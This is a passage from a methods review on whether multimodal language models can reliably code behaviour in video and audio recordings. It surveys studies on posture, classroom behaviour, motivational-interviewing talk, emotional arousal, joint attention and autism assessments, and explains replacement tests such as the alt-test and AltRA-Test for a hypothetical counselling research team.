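7. *Settle ties by choosing the route with fewer steps that can go wrong.* Cost need not decide the matter if the team runs an open model. At commercial cloud prices, Pipal and colleagues' method with frames and audio cost about a dollar or less per thousand news videos, so 20,000 segments might cost around 20 dollars.
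8. *Write down the whole route and keep it fixed.* The record should include the recogniser and its version, the number and size of the frames, the length of the audio clips, and the order of the material in the prompt. Then run the chosen route once on the test segments.

The team may end up using a transcript to code open questions, sound and frames to code interruptions, and native video to code nods. That would require three runs and three sets of agreement figures, because a good result with one type of input doesn't show how well another works. If the model's agreement figures for some code are well below Anna and Ben's with every type of input, people should continue to code it.

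## Which behaviours multimodal models have coded well or badly

Multimodal models generally agree less with human coders when a code requires more interpretation, though results are also poor for some plainly visible behaviours. A coder can mark "sits" just by looking, but to mark "is losing interest" she has to notice several small things, remember how the person behaved a minute ago, and decide what the change means. Researchers have tested models on both kinds of code and on many in between.

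A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well human coders agree on the same recordings and what a coder would score by giving the same answer every time. That second score can be high when a behaviour is very common or very rare. Most of the tests used models that their makers have since replaced. A poor score for an older model is a reason to check a newer one carefully, but it doesn't prove that the newer one will fail.

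### Posture, gaze and gesture

Whitehead, Nguyen and Järvelä (2025), in *Utilizing Multimodal Large Language Models for Video Analysis of Posture*, filmed 52 trainee teachers working on a physics task in groups of three or four. Software cropped an image of each person from the video once a second. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, received each image separately with a list of nine postures. On a random sample of 1,312 images, the researchers compared GPT-4o's codes with a person's, and two people's codes with each other. They also had GPT-4o code images twice. The values in the table are Cohen's kappas.

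| Posture | Two people | GPT-4o and a person | GPT-4o, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Standing | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Hand near the face | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Using mouse or keyboard | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Holding an object for the task | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Hands touching each other | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Hands on lap | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Arms resting on the table | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
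| Leaning on the table | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o was nearly as good as a second person at telling sitting from standing. The two lowest kappas have different causes. For arms on the table, GPT-4o and the person disagreed on 401 images, almost a third of the sample. For leaning on the table, they disagreed on only 36, but so few people leaned that those 36 lowered kappa to 0.33. The last column shows stability, the weakest of Krippendorff's three kinds of evidence. GPT-4o coded "arms resting on the table" much the same way in both runs, but differently from the human coders.

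Whitehead and colleagues examined 90 of the mismatches. Sometimes a neighbour's arm reached into the picture, or a tight crop hid the chair so that a seated person seemed to be standing. They attribute mismatches on codes such as arms on the table to definitions that did not cover all the ways the posture can look. A team could fix all of these problems before changing the model, although the study did not test whether fixing them helps. The results may also overstate how well GPT-4o codes behaviour, because the researchers cut 30 behaviours to nine partly by checking which ones it could interpret, and they removed unclear images.

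The classroom study by Zhou and colleagues shows why it is useful to compare a model with a coder who gives every clip the same answer. They tested Molmo2-8B, a small open model, on 121 ten-second clips. Agreement between their two trained coders was above a kappa of 0.75 for every behaviour. They conclude that the model detected behaviour involving objects more reliably than behaviour between people. The next table gives the model's F1 scores with the camera view from above, across four frame rates, beside the F1 of a coder who marks every clip "yes".

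| Behaviour | Clips that show it | Molmo2-8B | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the worksheet | 110 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.95 |
| Leans forward | 104 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.92 |
| Uses the worksheet | 99 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.90 |
| Looks at the laptop | 84 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.82 |
| Uses the laptop | 74 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.76 |
| Moves closer to a neighbour | 64 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.69 |
| Gestures | 26 | 0.21–0.39 | 0.35 |
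| Nods | 21 | 0.00–0.36 | 0.30 |
| Looks at another student | 20 | 0.17–0.40 | 0.28 |

The highest score in the table, 0.96 for looking at the worksheet, is therefore almost no evidence of skill. The laptop codes are better evidence. At one frame a second, the published accuracy and F1 for looking at the laptop imply a kappa of about 0.8, close to what two people might achieve. For gestures, nods and glances at other students, the model was at best slightly better than always answering "yes". In more than half the clips a student moved closer to a neighbour, and the model missed nearly all of these. Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of relating people to each other, but that cannot explain the poor result for nods, which involve only one person.

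Vision may be the weak point of multimodal models when they code classroom behaviour. Vanderbilt University's *A novel approach to evaluating the effectiveness of large language models* (2026) reports that, even without raw video, text-based models such as GPT-5 could outperform Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that processes images and video.

### From camera angles to symbols

Codes are hard to compare across studies because the recordings, coders and models all differ. *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (Paekivi and Karjus, 2026) avoided this by having one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google has since released newer Gemini models), apply 77 codes to about 9,650 videos from Estonian brands and organisations. Three paid students coded parts of a validation sample, and at least two of them coded 57 of the videos. The researchers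 compared the model's codes with the students' majority answer.

| Group of codes | Students' alpha | Gemini's accuracy | Gemini's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.58 | 79% | 0.54 |
| Picture | 0.63 | 79% | 0.40 |
| Editing | 0.45 | 72% | 0.52 |
| How the video addresses viewers | 0.59 | 46% | 0.33 |
| Narrative structure | 0.40 | 63% | 0.34 |
| Dramatic elements, such as act or purpose | 0.07 | 57% | 0.20 |
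| Signs and symbols | −0.09 | 54% | 0.24 |

The students agreed perfectly with each other on several codes about what anyone can see or hear, such as the camera angle or whether someone had changed the video's speed, and Gemini matched them on these more than 87 per cent of the time. On codes that depended on theories of drama or symbolism, the students' agreement was close to chance or below it, and Gemini's macro-F1 was also low.

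Gemini's mistakes on the interpretive codes were mostly in the same direction. In 86 per cent of the disagreements about dramatic conflict, it named a specific type of conflict where the students had found none. It also described the relationship between creator and viewer as more familiar than the students did. A counselling team using a model to code "confronts the client" should check whether it similarly reports confrontation where human coders find none.

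The students were undergraduates without specialist knowledge, and they had only a general task description and the wording of each question. Coders with a proper codebook and some weeks of practice might agree much more often, so the students' low agreement does not prove that these codes cannot be applied reliably.

### What clients say, and when a phase of therapy begins

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Researchers who study it code client remarks as *change talk* (in favour of change), *sustain talk* (against it) or neutral. Han, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction*, gave Qwen3-Omni audio of 898 remarks from five sessions with college students, which trained coders had already labelled. The model coded each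 remark twelve times, using four different prompts, and the most frequent answer became the code.

This procedure gave the right code for 53 per cent of remarks, with a macro-F1 of 0.46. A single plain prompt was right 46 per cent of the time, and calling every remark neutral would have been right 44 per cent of the time. Adding the transcript raised accuracy to 55 per cent. Han and colleagues report no agreement between human coders, so we can't tell from this study how close the model came to the highest accuracy achievable. The comparison was also uneven, because the model heard each remark alone, about seven seconds on average, while the human coders worked with the whole session. The Qwen team has since introduced Qwen3.5-Omni.

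Some of the errors look like problems with the codebook. One client remembered that life had been better in the first year of college, and the model coded this as change talk, although the rules treat such a memory as neutral. Another said that drinking during the week disrupted classes the next day. Human coders often count such remarks as change talk because they describe a harm from drinking, but the model coded this one as neutral. A prompt that states both rules with examples might prevent these mistakes without any improvement in how the model processes audio, and it would be the obvious thing to try before abandoning the code.

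Finding where a phase of therapy begins seems to need less interpretation than judging a client's motives. In *Fine-Tuning Large Audio-Language Models with LoRA for Precise Temporal Localization*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-Audio, a now superseded model, to find the start and end of three phases in recordings of prolonged exposure therapy. In this therapy, clients with post-traumatic stress recount the traumatic memory in detail, and the recounting was one of the three phases. The average error on 47 test sessions was 5.3 seconds.

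The model achieved that precision on 30-second excerpts already known to contain the boundary, taken from sessions that last an hour or more. Always guessing the middle of such an excerpt would be wrong by 7.5 seconds on average. With one-minute excerpts the model's error was about 10 seconds, against 15 for guessing the middle, and with two-minute excerpts it was about 21, against 30. At all three lengths, the model's error was roughly a third smaller than that of guessing the middle. A team with an unmarked recording would not know which excerpt to supply, and the study did not test a search through the whole session.

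The reference times are another weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that is also out of date, proposed them from transcripts. Trained raters checked about 30 sessions and found 94 per cent of the times accurate to within 5 to 10 seconds, but they had started from the model's answers. The reference times were therefore uncertain by about as much as the error BN and colleagues were measuring.

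### Emotion performed by actors and shown in parliament

Licht (2026), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, tested whether models could rate emotional arousal, meaning how intensely a speaker expresses emotion. In one set of laboratory recordings, actors faced the camera and spoke one of two sentences, such as "Dogs are sitting by the door", in an assigned emotion. Ten people rated each clip, and their average ratings had a reliability of 0.74, which is roughly the correlation to expect between the averages of two such panels. The best model, Qwen3-Omni in its "Thinking" version with reasoning switched off, reached a correlation of 0.715 with the human averages after seeing five rated examples. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.671. Both results were close to the correlation expected from a second panel of ten people.

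The other recordings showed Question Time in Canada's House of Commons. Human coders' average ratings were more reliable here, at 0.83, but the models did much worse. The highest correlation with the human ratings was 0.456, from Gemini 3 Flash with five examples and reasoning switched on. Its ratings accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the human ratings.

Politicians often spoke facing away from the camera, with other people and noise around them. Licht therefore masked parts of the picture and cleaned the sound, but neither consistently improved the ratings. Larger models did not close the gap between actors and politicians, which may have more to do with how people express feeling. An actor told to say a meaningless sentence angrily has to put all the anger into voice and face, whereas a politician may usually speak loudly or may restrain the anger. Whatever the cause, a high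 score on actors is poor evidence of how well a model would code counselling clients, who also do not perform for the camera.

Even in the laboratory, the models could put the clips in roughly the right order, but researchers could not rely on the scores themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-Omni's typical error was 0.134, only slightly below the 0.145 that would come from giving every clip the average human rating. Gemini 3 Flash's typical error was higher than both, at 0.205.

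When human coders rated the arousal of the parliamentary speeches from transcripts, their ratings correlated at only 0.12 with ratings from video, so transcripts could not replace recordings for coding arousal in these speeches. For sentiment, which is whether a speech is positive or negative, the correlation was 0.71, and the models rated sentiment better from text than from video.

Licht also compared errors for men and women. On the actors' clips, all five models rated emotion lower than people did, and they tended to underrate men more, which made women look more emotional by comparison. The gap was 0.08 of the scale for Qwen3-Omni Instruct, 0.066 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.049 for Qwen2.5-Omni and almost zero for Qwen3-Omni Thinking. In the parliamentary recordings, four models had gaps of 0.02 to 0.03 in the same direction, while Qwen2.5-Omni had a gap of 0.04 in the opposite direction.

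Licht reports nearly all of these gaps as statistically significant, but the tests treat 120 resamples of the same data as 120 separate observations, which greatly understates the uncertainty. After a rough correction based on the published effect sizes, only the three larger gaps among the actors and Qwen2.5-Omni's gap in parliament remain significant. The human ratings may also be biased. People rated the female actors 0.055 higher than the male ones under the same conditions, and nobody knows whether the women expressed more emotion or the raters expected them to. If the raters' expectations caused the difference, a model that adds its own gap makes an existing bias worse.

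There is less evidence on subtler states. According to *Knowledge-Guided Multimodal Reasoning over Interacting Streams for Video-Level Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), Video-LLaVA had a macro-F1 of 0.28 for recognising ambivalence and hesitancy. But this was an early model with a simple prompt and no audio, which would contain many of the signs of a person's hesitation.

### Describing what a child does and judging what it means

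In joint attention, a child and another person attend to the same thing and know they are doing so together. Speech and language therapists use it as a sign of how a child's communication is developing. In *Towards Aligning Multimodal LLMs with Human Experts*, Shi and Choo (2026) separated describing such moments from judging their quality. They divided 25 YouTube videos of parents and children, most of them demonstrations made by professionals, into 638 five-second segments.

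Gemini 2.5 Pro described where the parent and child looked, what they did and what they said. Two members of the research team judged the descriptions correct for about 86 per cent of gazes, 88 per cent of actions and 87 per cent of vocalisations, with very high agreement between them (kappa 0.92). All three descriptions were correct in 81 per cent of cases. These figures may be somewhat high because the checkers could see the model's descriptions as they judged. Typical mistakes were attributing a child's babbling to the parent when the parent had been imitating it, and reporting that a child was looking at the parent when the child was looking at a toy aeroplane.

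The researchers corrected these errors and gave the descriptions to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to rate joint attention in each segment as strong, moderate or poor. Given many examples from the experts, it matched the majority of three experienced therapists in 64 per cent of segments (kappa 0.26). Labelling every segment "moderate" would have matched in 76 per cent. That approach would have missed all the strong segments, while GPT-4.1 found about two-thirds of them, but GPT-4.1 found only two of the ten poor ones.

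The therapists agreed little, with an alpha of 0.19. In one segment a child played with a toy aeroplane and announced a flight to the Bahamas without looking at the parent. One therapist called this strong joint attention because the child was clearly communicating, another called it moderate, and the third called it poor because there was no eye contact. All three had seen the same behaviour, but they had not agreed on a codebook. Each also marked only the stretches that seemed strong or poor, so part of the disagreement may reflect where they placed the boundaries.

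A comparison of three behaviours in autism assessments shows a similar change from movement to meaning. Kommineni, Bose and colleagues, in *Can Multimodal Foundation Models Help Analyze Child-Inclusive Autism Diagnostic Videos?*, a paper from the Interspeech conference in 2025, used recordings of sessions lasting about an hour. For privacy reasons they could not send the recordings to a commercial service, so they ran three open video models, all now superseded. These were Video-LLaMA2 7B and two LLaVA-NeXT models, one with about 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

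Each model looked for the behaviour in short segments of a session, and the session's score was the share of segments in which the model found it. The researchers then measured how well these scores ranked the sessions that clinicians had marked as showing the behaviour above the rest. On this measure, a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random ranking gets about the share of sessions that show the behaviour.

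| Behaviour | Sessions that show it | Random ranking | The three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overactivity | 34 of 82 | 0.41 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Tantrums or aggression | 7 of 83 | 0.08 | 0.04–0.54 |
| Anxiety | 10 of 83 | 0.12 | 0.19–0.28 |

The models could detect an overactive child leaving the chair and walking about. The tantrum results are too erratic to use. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.54 when it judged the video directly, but only 0.04 when it described the video first and a separate language model judged the description. For the smaller LLaVA-NeXT model, the same change raised the score from 0.04 to 0.54. Only seven sessions were positive, so a few changed rankings can produce swings this large. For anxiety, the models described ordinary hand movements during play as trembling. Kommineni and colleagues do not report how closely the clinicians agreed with each other, so unreliable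 reference codes could explain part of the difficulty with anxiety.

### Whether ambiguity sets the limit

A larger model may not help if therapists disagree about the toy aeroplane. *Position*, a 2026 position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the coding of behaviour on video in general is limited by polysemy, meaning that one visible behaviour can have several meanings, rather than by model size. For instance, a counsellor who completes a client's sentence may be cutting her off or showing that he understands.

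The evidence is a simulation with 18 codes adapted from a 1950 scheme for coding how people interact. The best possible coder knows exactly how likely each meaning of a behaviour is and always picks the most likely, so no model with the same information could do better. In the simulation, this coder was right 70 per cent of the time when each visible behaviour could stand for only one code, and 22 per cent of the time when each could stand for seven.

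This reasoning is correct, but it applies only to coders with the same information. In the same simulation, accuracy was 71 per cent with sound, picture and words combined, and 62 per cent with words alone. Hearing the previous minute can also rule out some meanings, and a codebook rule can prescribe how to code others. A more capable model might use that context better than a weaker one. The simulation can't refute this, because it describes an ideal coder instead of comparing small and large models.

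Studies of real recordings allow a more direct test of whether ambiguity limits the models. If it does, human coders should also do badly on the same material. They did for joint attention and for symbols in TikTok videos. But two people had a kappa of 0.83 for arms resting on the table, where GPT-4o reached only 0.35. Human ratings of arousal were more reliable for recordings from parliament than for those of actors, yet the models did worse on the parliament recordings. The students who coded TikTok videos agreed about as well on how a video addressed its viewers as on its sound, but Gemini's accuracy was 46 per cent for address and 79 per cent for sound.

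In Licht's results and those from the autism assessments, larger models were not consistently better, which supports half of the position paper's claim but doesn't show that ambiguity is the cause. Moezzi, Saleem and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in another ICML position paper, *Video LLMs Must Not Ignore the Pixel Dynamics in Plain Sight*. They argue that video models give too much weight to how a scene looks and too little to how it changes, and that the models fill in the most likely course of events even when the video shows something else. This would fit Molmo2's missed nods and perhaps the conflicts that Gemini found in ordinary advertisements.

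To find out which explanation applies to its own codes, the counselling team can have Anna and Ben first code some segments from exactly what the model receives, without the extra ten seconds or any knowledge of the session. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the model or its prompt is at fault. If they disagree until they see more of the session, the model needs more context too. If they still disagree after that, the team has to rewrite the definition or accept that the code records a personal judgement. The paper that makes the ambiguity argument also recommends reporting uncertainty for each segment instead of a single accuracy figure, which would help the team find cases where a definition fails to settle the code.

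### Which codes to give to a model

The best candidates for coding by a model are states that last several seconds, stay in plain view and look much the same to different coders. Examples include sitting, standing, using a laptop and leaving a chair, as well as technical features of a video such as the camera angle. Even for these, the team should compare the model with a baseline that always gives the same answer, and test the model on the team's own recordings.

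Brief or partly hidden movements, such as nods and hand positions, are worth trying again with a newer model. People code them reliably, and better images, clearer definitions or a stronger model might remove the causes of the known failures. The most recent of these tests, Pipal and colleagues' November 2026 comparison of input routes, covers only open models, so it provides little evidence about the largest commercial ones. Change talk and other speech acts with written rules also belong in this middle group. So does "interrupts", which none of these studies tested. It has a clear definition, but coding it requires knowing who spoke when, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes confused parent and child when their voices overlapped.

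People should still code anxiety, the intensity of emotion in natural conversation, the quality of a relationship and anything symbolic. A model could save them some work by noting where a child looked or what a parent said, if someone checks the notes against the video. But human coders are not always reliable either. Three experienced therapists agreed with an alpha of only 0.19, so they need to write a shared definition before a person or a model can apply the code.

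## Testing whether the model can stand in for a human coder

Anna and Ben's kappa of 0.78 is evidence of how consistently people with their training apply the codebook. They trained on the same clips and heard the same corrections, and another team could probably train two more people to code much as they do. A language model receives the codebook but none of this training, so we can't assume it will be as reliable. Published reliability figures for human coders have the same limit. The two people who applied TalkMoves for Luca Focsan and colleagues had PhDs in the learning sciences and more than twenty years of teaching experience, so their high agreement on audio sessions shows only how consistently people with similar expertise can apply that codebook.

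Replacing some human codes with a model's can greatly reduce agreement. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.90 among human coders on a text collection called Loneliness. When a model's codes replaced one in every three human codes, alpha fell to 0.61 with the best of eleven models and to 0.18 with the worst.

The team therefore has to test the model coder directly. They can compare its codes with the human ones, but the human codes also contain mistakes, which limit how well any model can score.

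### What a perfect model would score

Suppose half of all segments contain an interruption, and Anna and Ben each code 90 per cent of segments correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so Anna is no more likely to be wrong on a segment Ben got wrong than on one he got right. They agree on 82 per cent of segments, made up of the 81 per cent they both get right and the 1 per cent they both get wrong. Chance agreement is 50 per cent, so their kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64.

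A model that coded every segment correctly would agree with Anna on the 90 per cent that she got right, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. Its kappa with Ben would also be 0.80. A model could score higher only by repeating their mistakes, so a team that had set its threshold at 0.85 would reject the model even though all its codes were correct.

The limit is lower for rare codes. If interruptions occur in 10 per cent of segments, and Anna and Ben each still correctly code 90 per cent of the interruptions and 90 per cent of the other segments, the kappa between them is 0.39 and a perfect model's kappa with either of them is 0.59.

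The team doesn't know how often its coders are right, but it can estimate the limit from their agreement. If two coders are equally accurate, make independent errors and use the code about as often as the behaviour occurs, a perfect model's kappa with either of them is the square root of their kappa with each other. In the balanced example, the coders' kappa is 0.64, so the limit is 0.80. For Anna and Ben, whose kappa is 0.78, the limit would be about 0.88.

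Combining the answers of several coders raises the limit. If three people are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority answer is right 97 per cent of the time, and a perfect model's kappa with that majority is 0.94 in the balanced example. This is a good reason to score a model against a majority or an expert's settled codes rather than against one person.

All of this assumes that coders' errors are independent, which may not be true of people with the same training. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) acknowledges that even experts could make correlated errors, and that errors in the human labels would make GPT-4 look worse than it was. As a partial remedy, the study also scored a conventional classifier on the same labels, since the same label errors would affect both programs. But human errors can also make a model look better than it is if the model makes the same ones, and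 adding more coders with the same habits would not reveal this.

### Leaving out one human at a time

A fixed threshold can reject a good model because the human codes are noisy. One solution is to give a human coder the same test and see whether the model does about as well. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure, usually called the alt-test, that gives a yes-or-no result. The counselling team would need a third trained coder, Carla, and would proceed as follows.

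1. Anna, Ben and Carla separately code the same randomly chosen segments, and the model codes them too.
2. The team leaves Anna out. For each segment, it notes how many of the other two coders Anna agrees with and how many the model agrees with.
3. It calculates the share of segments on which the model did at least as well as Anna, and the share on which Anna did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
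4. It subtracts a margin from Anna's share, because people cost more than a model, and tests whether the model's share is significantly higher than the result.
5. It repeats this with Ben left out, and then Carla. Three tests give three chances of a lucky success, so it applies a correction (the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure) that demands smaller p-values.
6. The share of humans for whom the model passes is its *winning rate*. If this is at least 0.5, the model can replace a human coder.

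Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the human coders are experts, 0.15 when they are trained coders such as students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. Suppose the results for 100 segments are these.

| Coder left out | Model closer to the other two | Human closer | Tied | p-value, margin 0.15 | p-value, margin 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 12 | 79 | 0.005 | < 0.001 |
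| Ben | 4 | 12 | 84 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| Carla | 2 | 12 | 86 | 0.085 | 0.003 |

The "human closer" column has the same number in every row because, with three human coders and a yes-or-no code, a human can be closer than the model only when all three humans agree and the model disagrees with them. That happened on 12 segments.

With three tests, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.009, the next below 0.018 and the largest below 0.027. At a margin of 0.15, only the comparison with Anna succeeds, so the winning rate is one third and the model fails. Without the correction, the comparison with Ben would also have succeeded and the model would have passed. At a margin of 0.20, all three comparisons succeed, although the model did no better and was further from the group than any of the humans. "Winning" against Carla means only that the model is not too much worse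 than she is. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that a researcher can justify, so the team has to choose and justify its margin before it sees the codes.

They tested six models, all since superseded, on ten collections of texts and images. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. Results often differed between codes in the same collection. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, every model they tested passed for colour features, such as a bluish glow, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A team with several codes therefore needs a separate test result for each code.

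The basic version has a serious weakness with rare codes, because a model can pass without ever detecting them. Suppose that, in 100 segments, all three coders mark the same six interruptions, each coder also marks one that the other two don't, and the model answers "no" every time. Against each coder, the model loses on the six shared interruptions, wins on the one segment that only that coder marked, and ties on the rest. At a margin of 0.15, it passes against all three coders with p-values of about 0.0001.

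Something similar happened when experts rated the consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, and 89 per cent of the ratings were 5. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly 5s passed the test for consistency, although its ratings across the whole collection had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by weighting each segment by how rare its majority answer is, so that the yes segments count as much in total as the no segments. With these weights, the model that always says "no" fails by a wide margin, so the counselling team should use the weighted version.

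Calderon and colleagues say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, or 100 to 150 if the margin is 0.1. They advise against running the test with only two humans, because it would then show only which of the two the model resembles more. A team that trusts one expert's codes can instead check whether the model or less experienced coders match the expert better.

### Replacing one code in three

The alt-test requires the same people to code every item, which large projects often can't arrange because coders join and leave. In November 2026, Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the alt-test, published a second procedure, AltRA-Test, that removes this requirement. It works directly on the agreement coefficient.

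A computer randomly draws segments from the coded set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as that set. It draws three human codes for each segment, then calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the whole sample. Next, it replaces one of the three codes on every segment with the model's code and recalculates alpha. If the model codes about as well as the people, the two alphas will be close. The computer repeats the whole procedure several hundred times to show how much the difference between them varies.

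The model passes if, in at least 95 per cent of the repetitions, mixing in its codes lowers alpha by no more than a small margin. The margin is 0.1 times the human disagreement, which is one minus the human alpha. If Anna, Ben and Carla have an alpha of 0.78, the margin is 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.022, so alpha with the model's codes mixed in must stay at or above about 0.758.

This version handles rare codes better than the unweighted alt-test. In the example with six shared interruptions, the humans' alpha is 0.85, and the model that codes every case "no" would lower it to about 0.40.

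Omar and colleagues tested the procedure on small photographs of objects and animals for which the right answers are known. They applied it to 45 combinations of model and prompting method. It passed eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as a typical human coder, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. In simulations, it also accepted more good models than the alt-test did, while wrongly accepting bad ones at the same rate.

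They then tested 18 models on 20 collections. With a standard prompt that asks for reasoning before the answer, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and collection. In 49 of those 71, alpha was higher with the model's codes than with the humans' codes alone. Taking the best of up to five prompting methods for each model raises the number of passes to 95, but that figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best method on the same items they used for the test. Results depended more on the collection than on the model. For instance, all eleven text models passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on Loneliness.

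Models that passed with 300 items often also passed with about 100, but the simulations showed that more items are needed for yes-or-no codes and when few people code each item. "Interrupts" is a rare yes-or-no code with three coders, so the counselling team should plan on several hundred segments. Its 400 test segments would be enough if Carla also codes them. Half of them come from the segments that the screening tool flagged, so the team has to apply the sampling weights when calculating both alphas.

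These experiments provide little evidence about coding recorded behaviour. The two audio collections were about the quality of synthetic speech, the video collection was about preferences between computer-generated clips, and alpha among the human coders was 0.05 or less in all three. The closest match is a set of still photographs of faces, which people sorted by expression with an alpha of 0.51. Alpha was 0.54 with codes from Gemini 3.1 Pro mixed in, and between 0.28 and 0.42 with codes from the open models. A still face is much simpler than a conversation, so the counselling team would have to run the test on its own segments.

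### Why the team needs an absolute threshold too

Both procedures compare the model with the particular people who did the coding. If those people agree poorly, a model can match them and still produce useless codes. The three therapists who rated joint attention for Shi and Choo had an alpha of 0.19. A model that behaved like a fourth therapist would leave alpha roughly unchanged and might well pass AltRA-Test, but a study based on its codes would be no sounder than one based on the therapists' codes.

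The margin makes this worse, because it grows as human agreement falls. A model may lower agreement by 0.005 when human alpha is 0.95, and by 0.081 when it is 0.19. Omar and colleagues found that a model that answers at random starts to pass when human alpha is below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. That threshold excludes random answers but is far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

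An absolute threshold used alone can reject a perfect model because the reference codes are noisy, as in the example of Anna and Ben. It can also accept a model that is clearly worse than the people it would replace. For example, when Pipal and colleagues tested models on coding news as domestic or foreign, the best one reached an alpha of 0.70, which would have passed that minimum, although two trained coders had reached 0.97.

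The counselling team should therefore apply both. It first checks whether Anna, Ben and Carla's alpha reaches the level the team chose in advance. If the alpha is too low, the team revises the codebook before testing the model. Otherwise, the team runs a replacement test and also reports the model's agreement with the majority of the three coders.

If coders' errors are independent, the average of many coders' ratings can be reliable even when any two coders often disagree, as with the ten people who rated each actor's clip in Licht's study of emotion. A model could then be tested against that average. This does not work when coders disagree because they understand the category differently, since the average would mix several definitions.

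### How the choice of reference codes changes the verdict

The same codes assigned by a model can pass or fail depending on which human codes researchers compare them with. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) shows this using transcripts of language models talking to insistent users, who might demand a fake doctor's note or praise for a bad plan. The transcripts are not recordings of people, but the coding task resembles one from counselling. Coders marked, for example, whether the reply named the user's feelings or warned of consequences.

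Parikh and two student assistants separately coded 50 transcripts, the students after about 45 minutes of training. Alpha was 0.46 among the three humans and 0.66 among six model coders. Four of the six model coders passed the alt-test against all three humans, with a margin of 0.1.

Parikh then reviewed the marks on which the human and machine coders had disagreed and decided them by a single set of written rules, which changed all three humans' codes. The three humans' alpha rose to 0.79. None of the six models passed against these corrected codes, but their majority vote passed against two of the three humans. Each human now agreed much better with the other two, so a model had to do much better to pass.

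The stricter result should not be taken as the true one, because Parikh had revised all three coders' codes. They were therefore no longer independent, and Parikh acknowledges that the 0.79 mostly measures the reviser's own consistency. When one coder is left out and compared with the others, the comparison is partly between Parikh's own decisions. The corrections also leaned towards the models. Of the 113 marks that Parikh accepted, 112 had been proposed by at least three of the six models. The agreement of 0.83 between the models' majority and the corrected codes would therefore give too favourable a picture if reported alone.

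Replacement tests should use the original, independent codes, because they measure whether a model does as well as a person working alone. Four models passed on that basis, but the people they matched had an alpha of 0.46, which fails the absolute threshold. The result therefore doesn't justify using either the people or the models for those codes. Settled codes should be used to measure how often the model is correct.

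Reference codes can also make a task look easier than it is. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 models on 1,000 invented social media posts about research, and the best inexpensive ones matched the reference codes 97 to 99 per cent of the time. However, Haman included only posts that three leading models had coded the same way, and then checked those codes, so posts on which the models disagreed were left out. Haman describes the result as applying to clearly classifiable cases. It doesn't show how a model would code more ambiguous behaviour, such as a counsellor finishing a client's sentence.

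### The case that models already match people

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes-or-no code from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text criticises an opponent or mentions taxes, and drew 100 texts for each code. The three researchers and 13 models separately coded all the texts using the same codebooks.

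The models agreed more with people on tasks where people agreed more with one another. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the average alpha among humans was 0.61, and twelve of the models averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. On the other seven, the human average was 0.28, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44. Only the oldest model did clearly worse.

People and models also had trouble with the same texts. On the better tasks, the models matched a given human 89 per cent of the time when the other two humans agreed, and 66 per cent of the time when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of what researchers call model error is ambiguity in the text or the codebook, and that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders.

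The evidence for shared difficulty is good, but the design does not fully support the conclusion about quality. The three humans had no training and never discussed a case, because the researchers wanted people and models to have the same information. This makes the comparison fair but sets a low standard, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree better. Only three of the 14 tasks had a human alpha above 0.667. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also helped draft the codebooks, which may have given models a small advantage.

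A further experiment is more useful to the counselling team. The researchers took a task on which their own alpha was only 0.27, wrote clearer definitions with explicit rules for mixed cases, and coded the same texts again. Their alpha rose to 0.64, perhaps partly because they had written the rules and already seen the texts. Neither advantage applied to the models, yet several of them now agreed with the humans at between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small, older models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow.

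Together with Parikh's results, this suggests that how a team improves agreement between its human coders affects whether the models improve too. Capable models improved along with the human coders when Nakamura and colleagues wrote their decisions into the codebook. Parikh settled the disagreements after the coding was finished, which improved the human codes but not the models' codes. This is another reason for the counselling team to record in the codebook whatever its coders settle in discussion.

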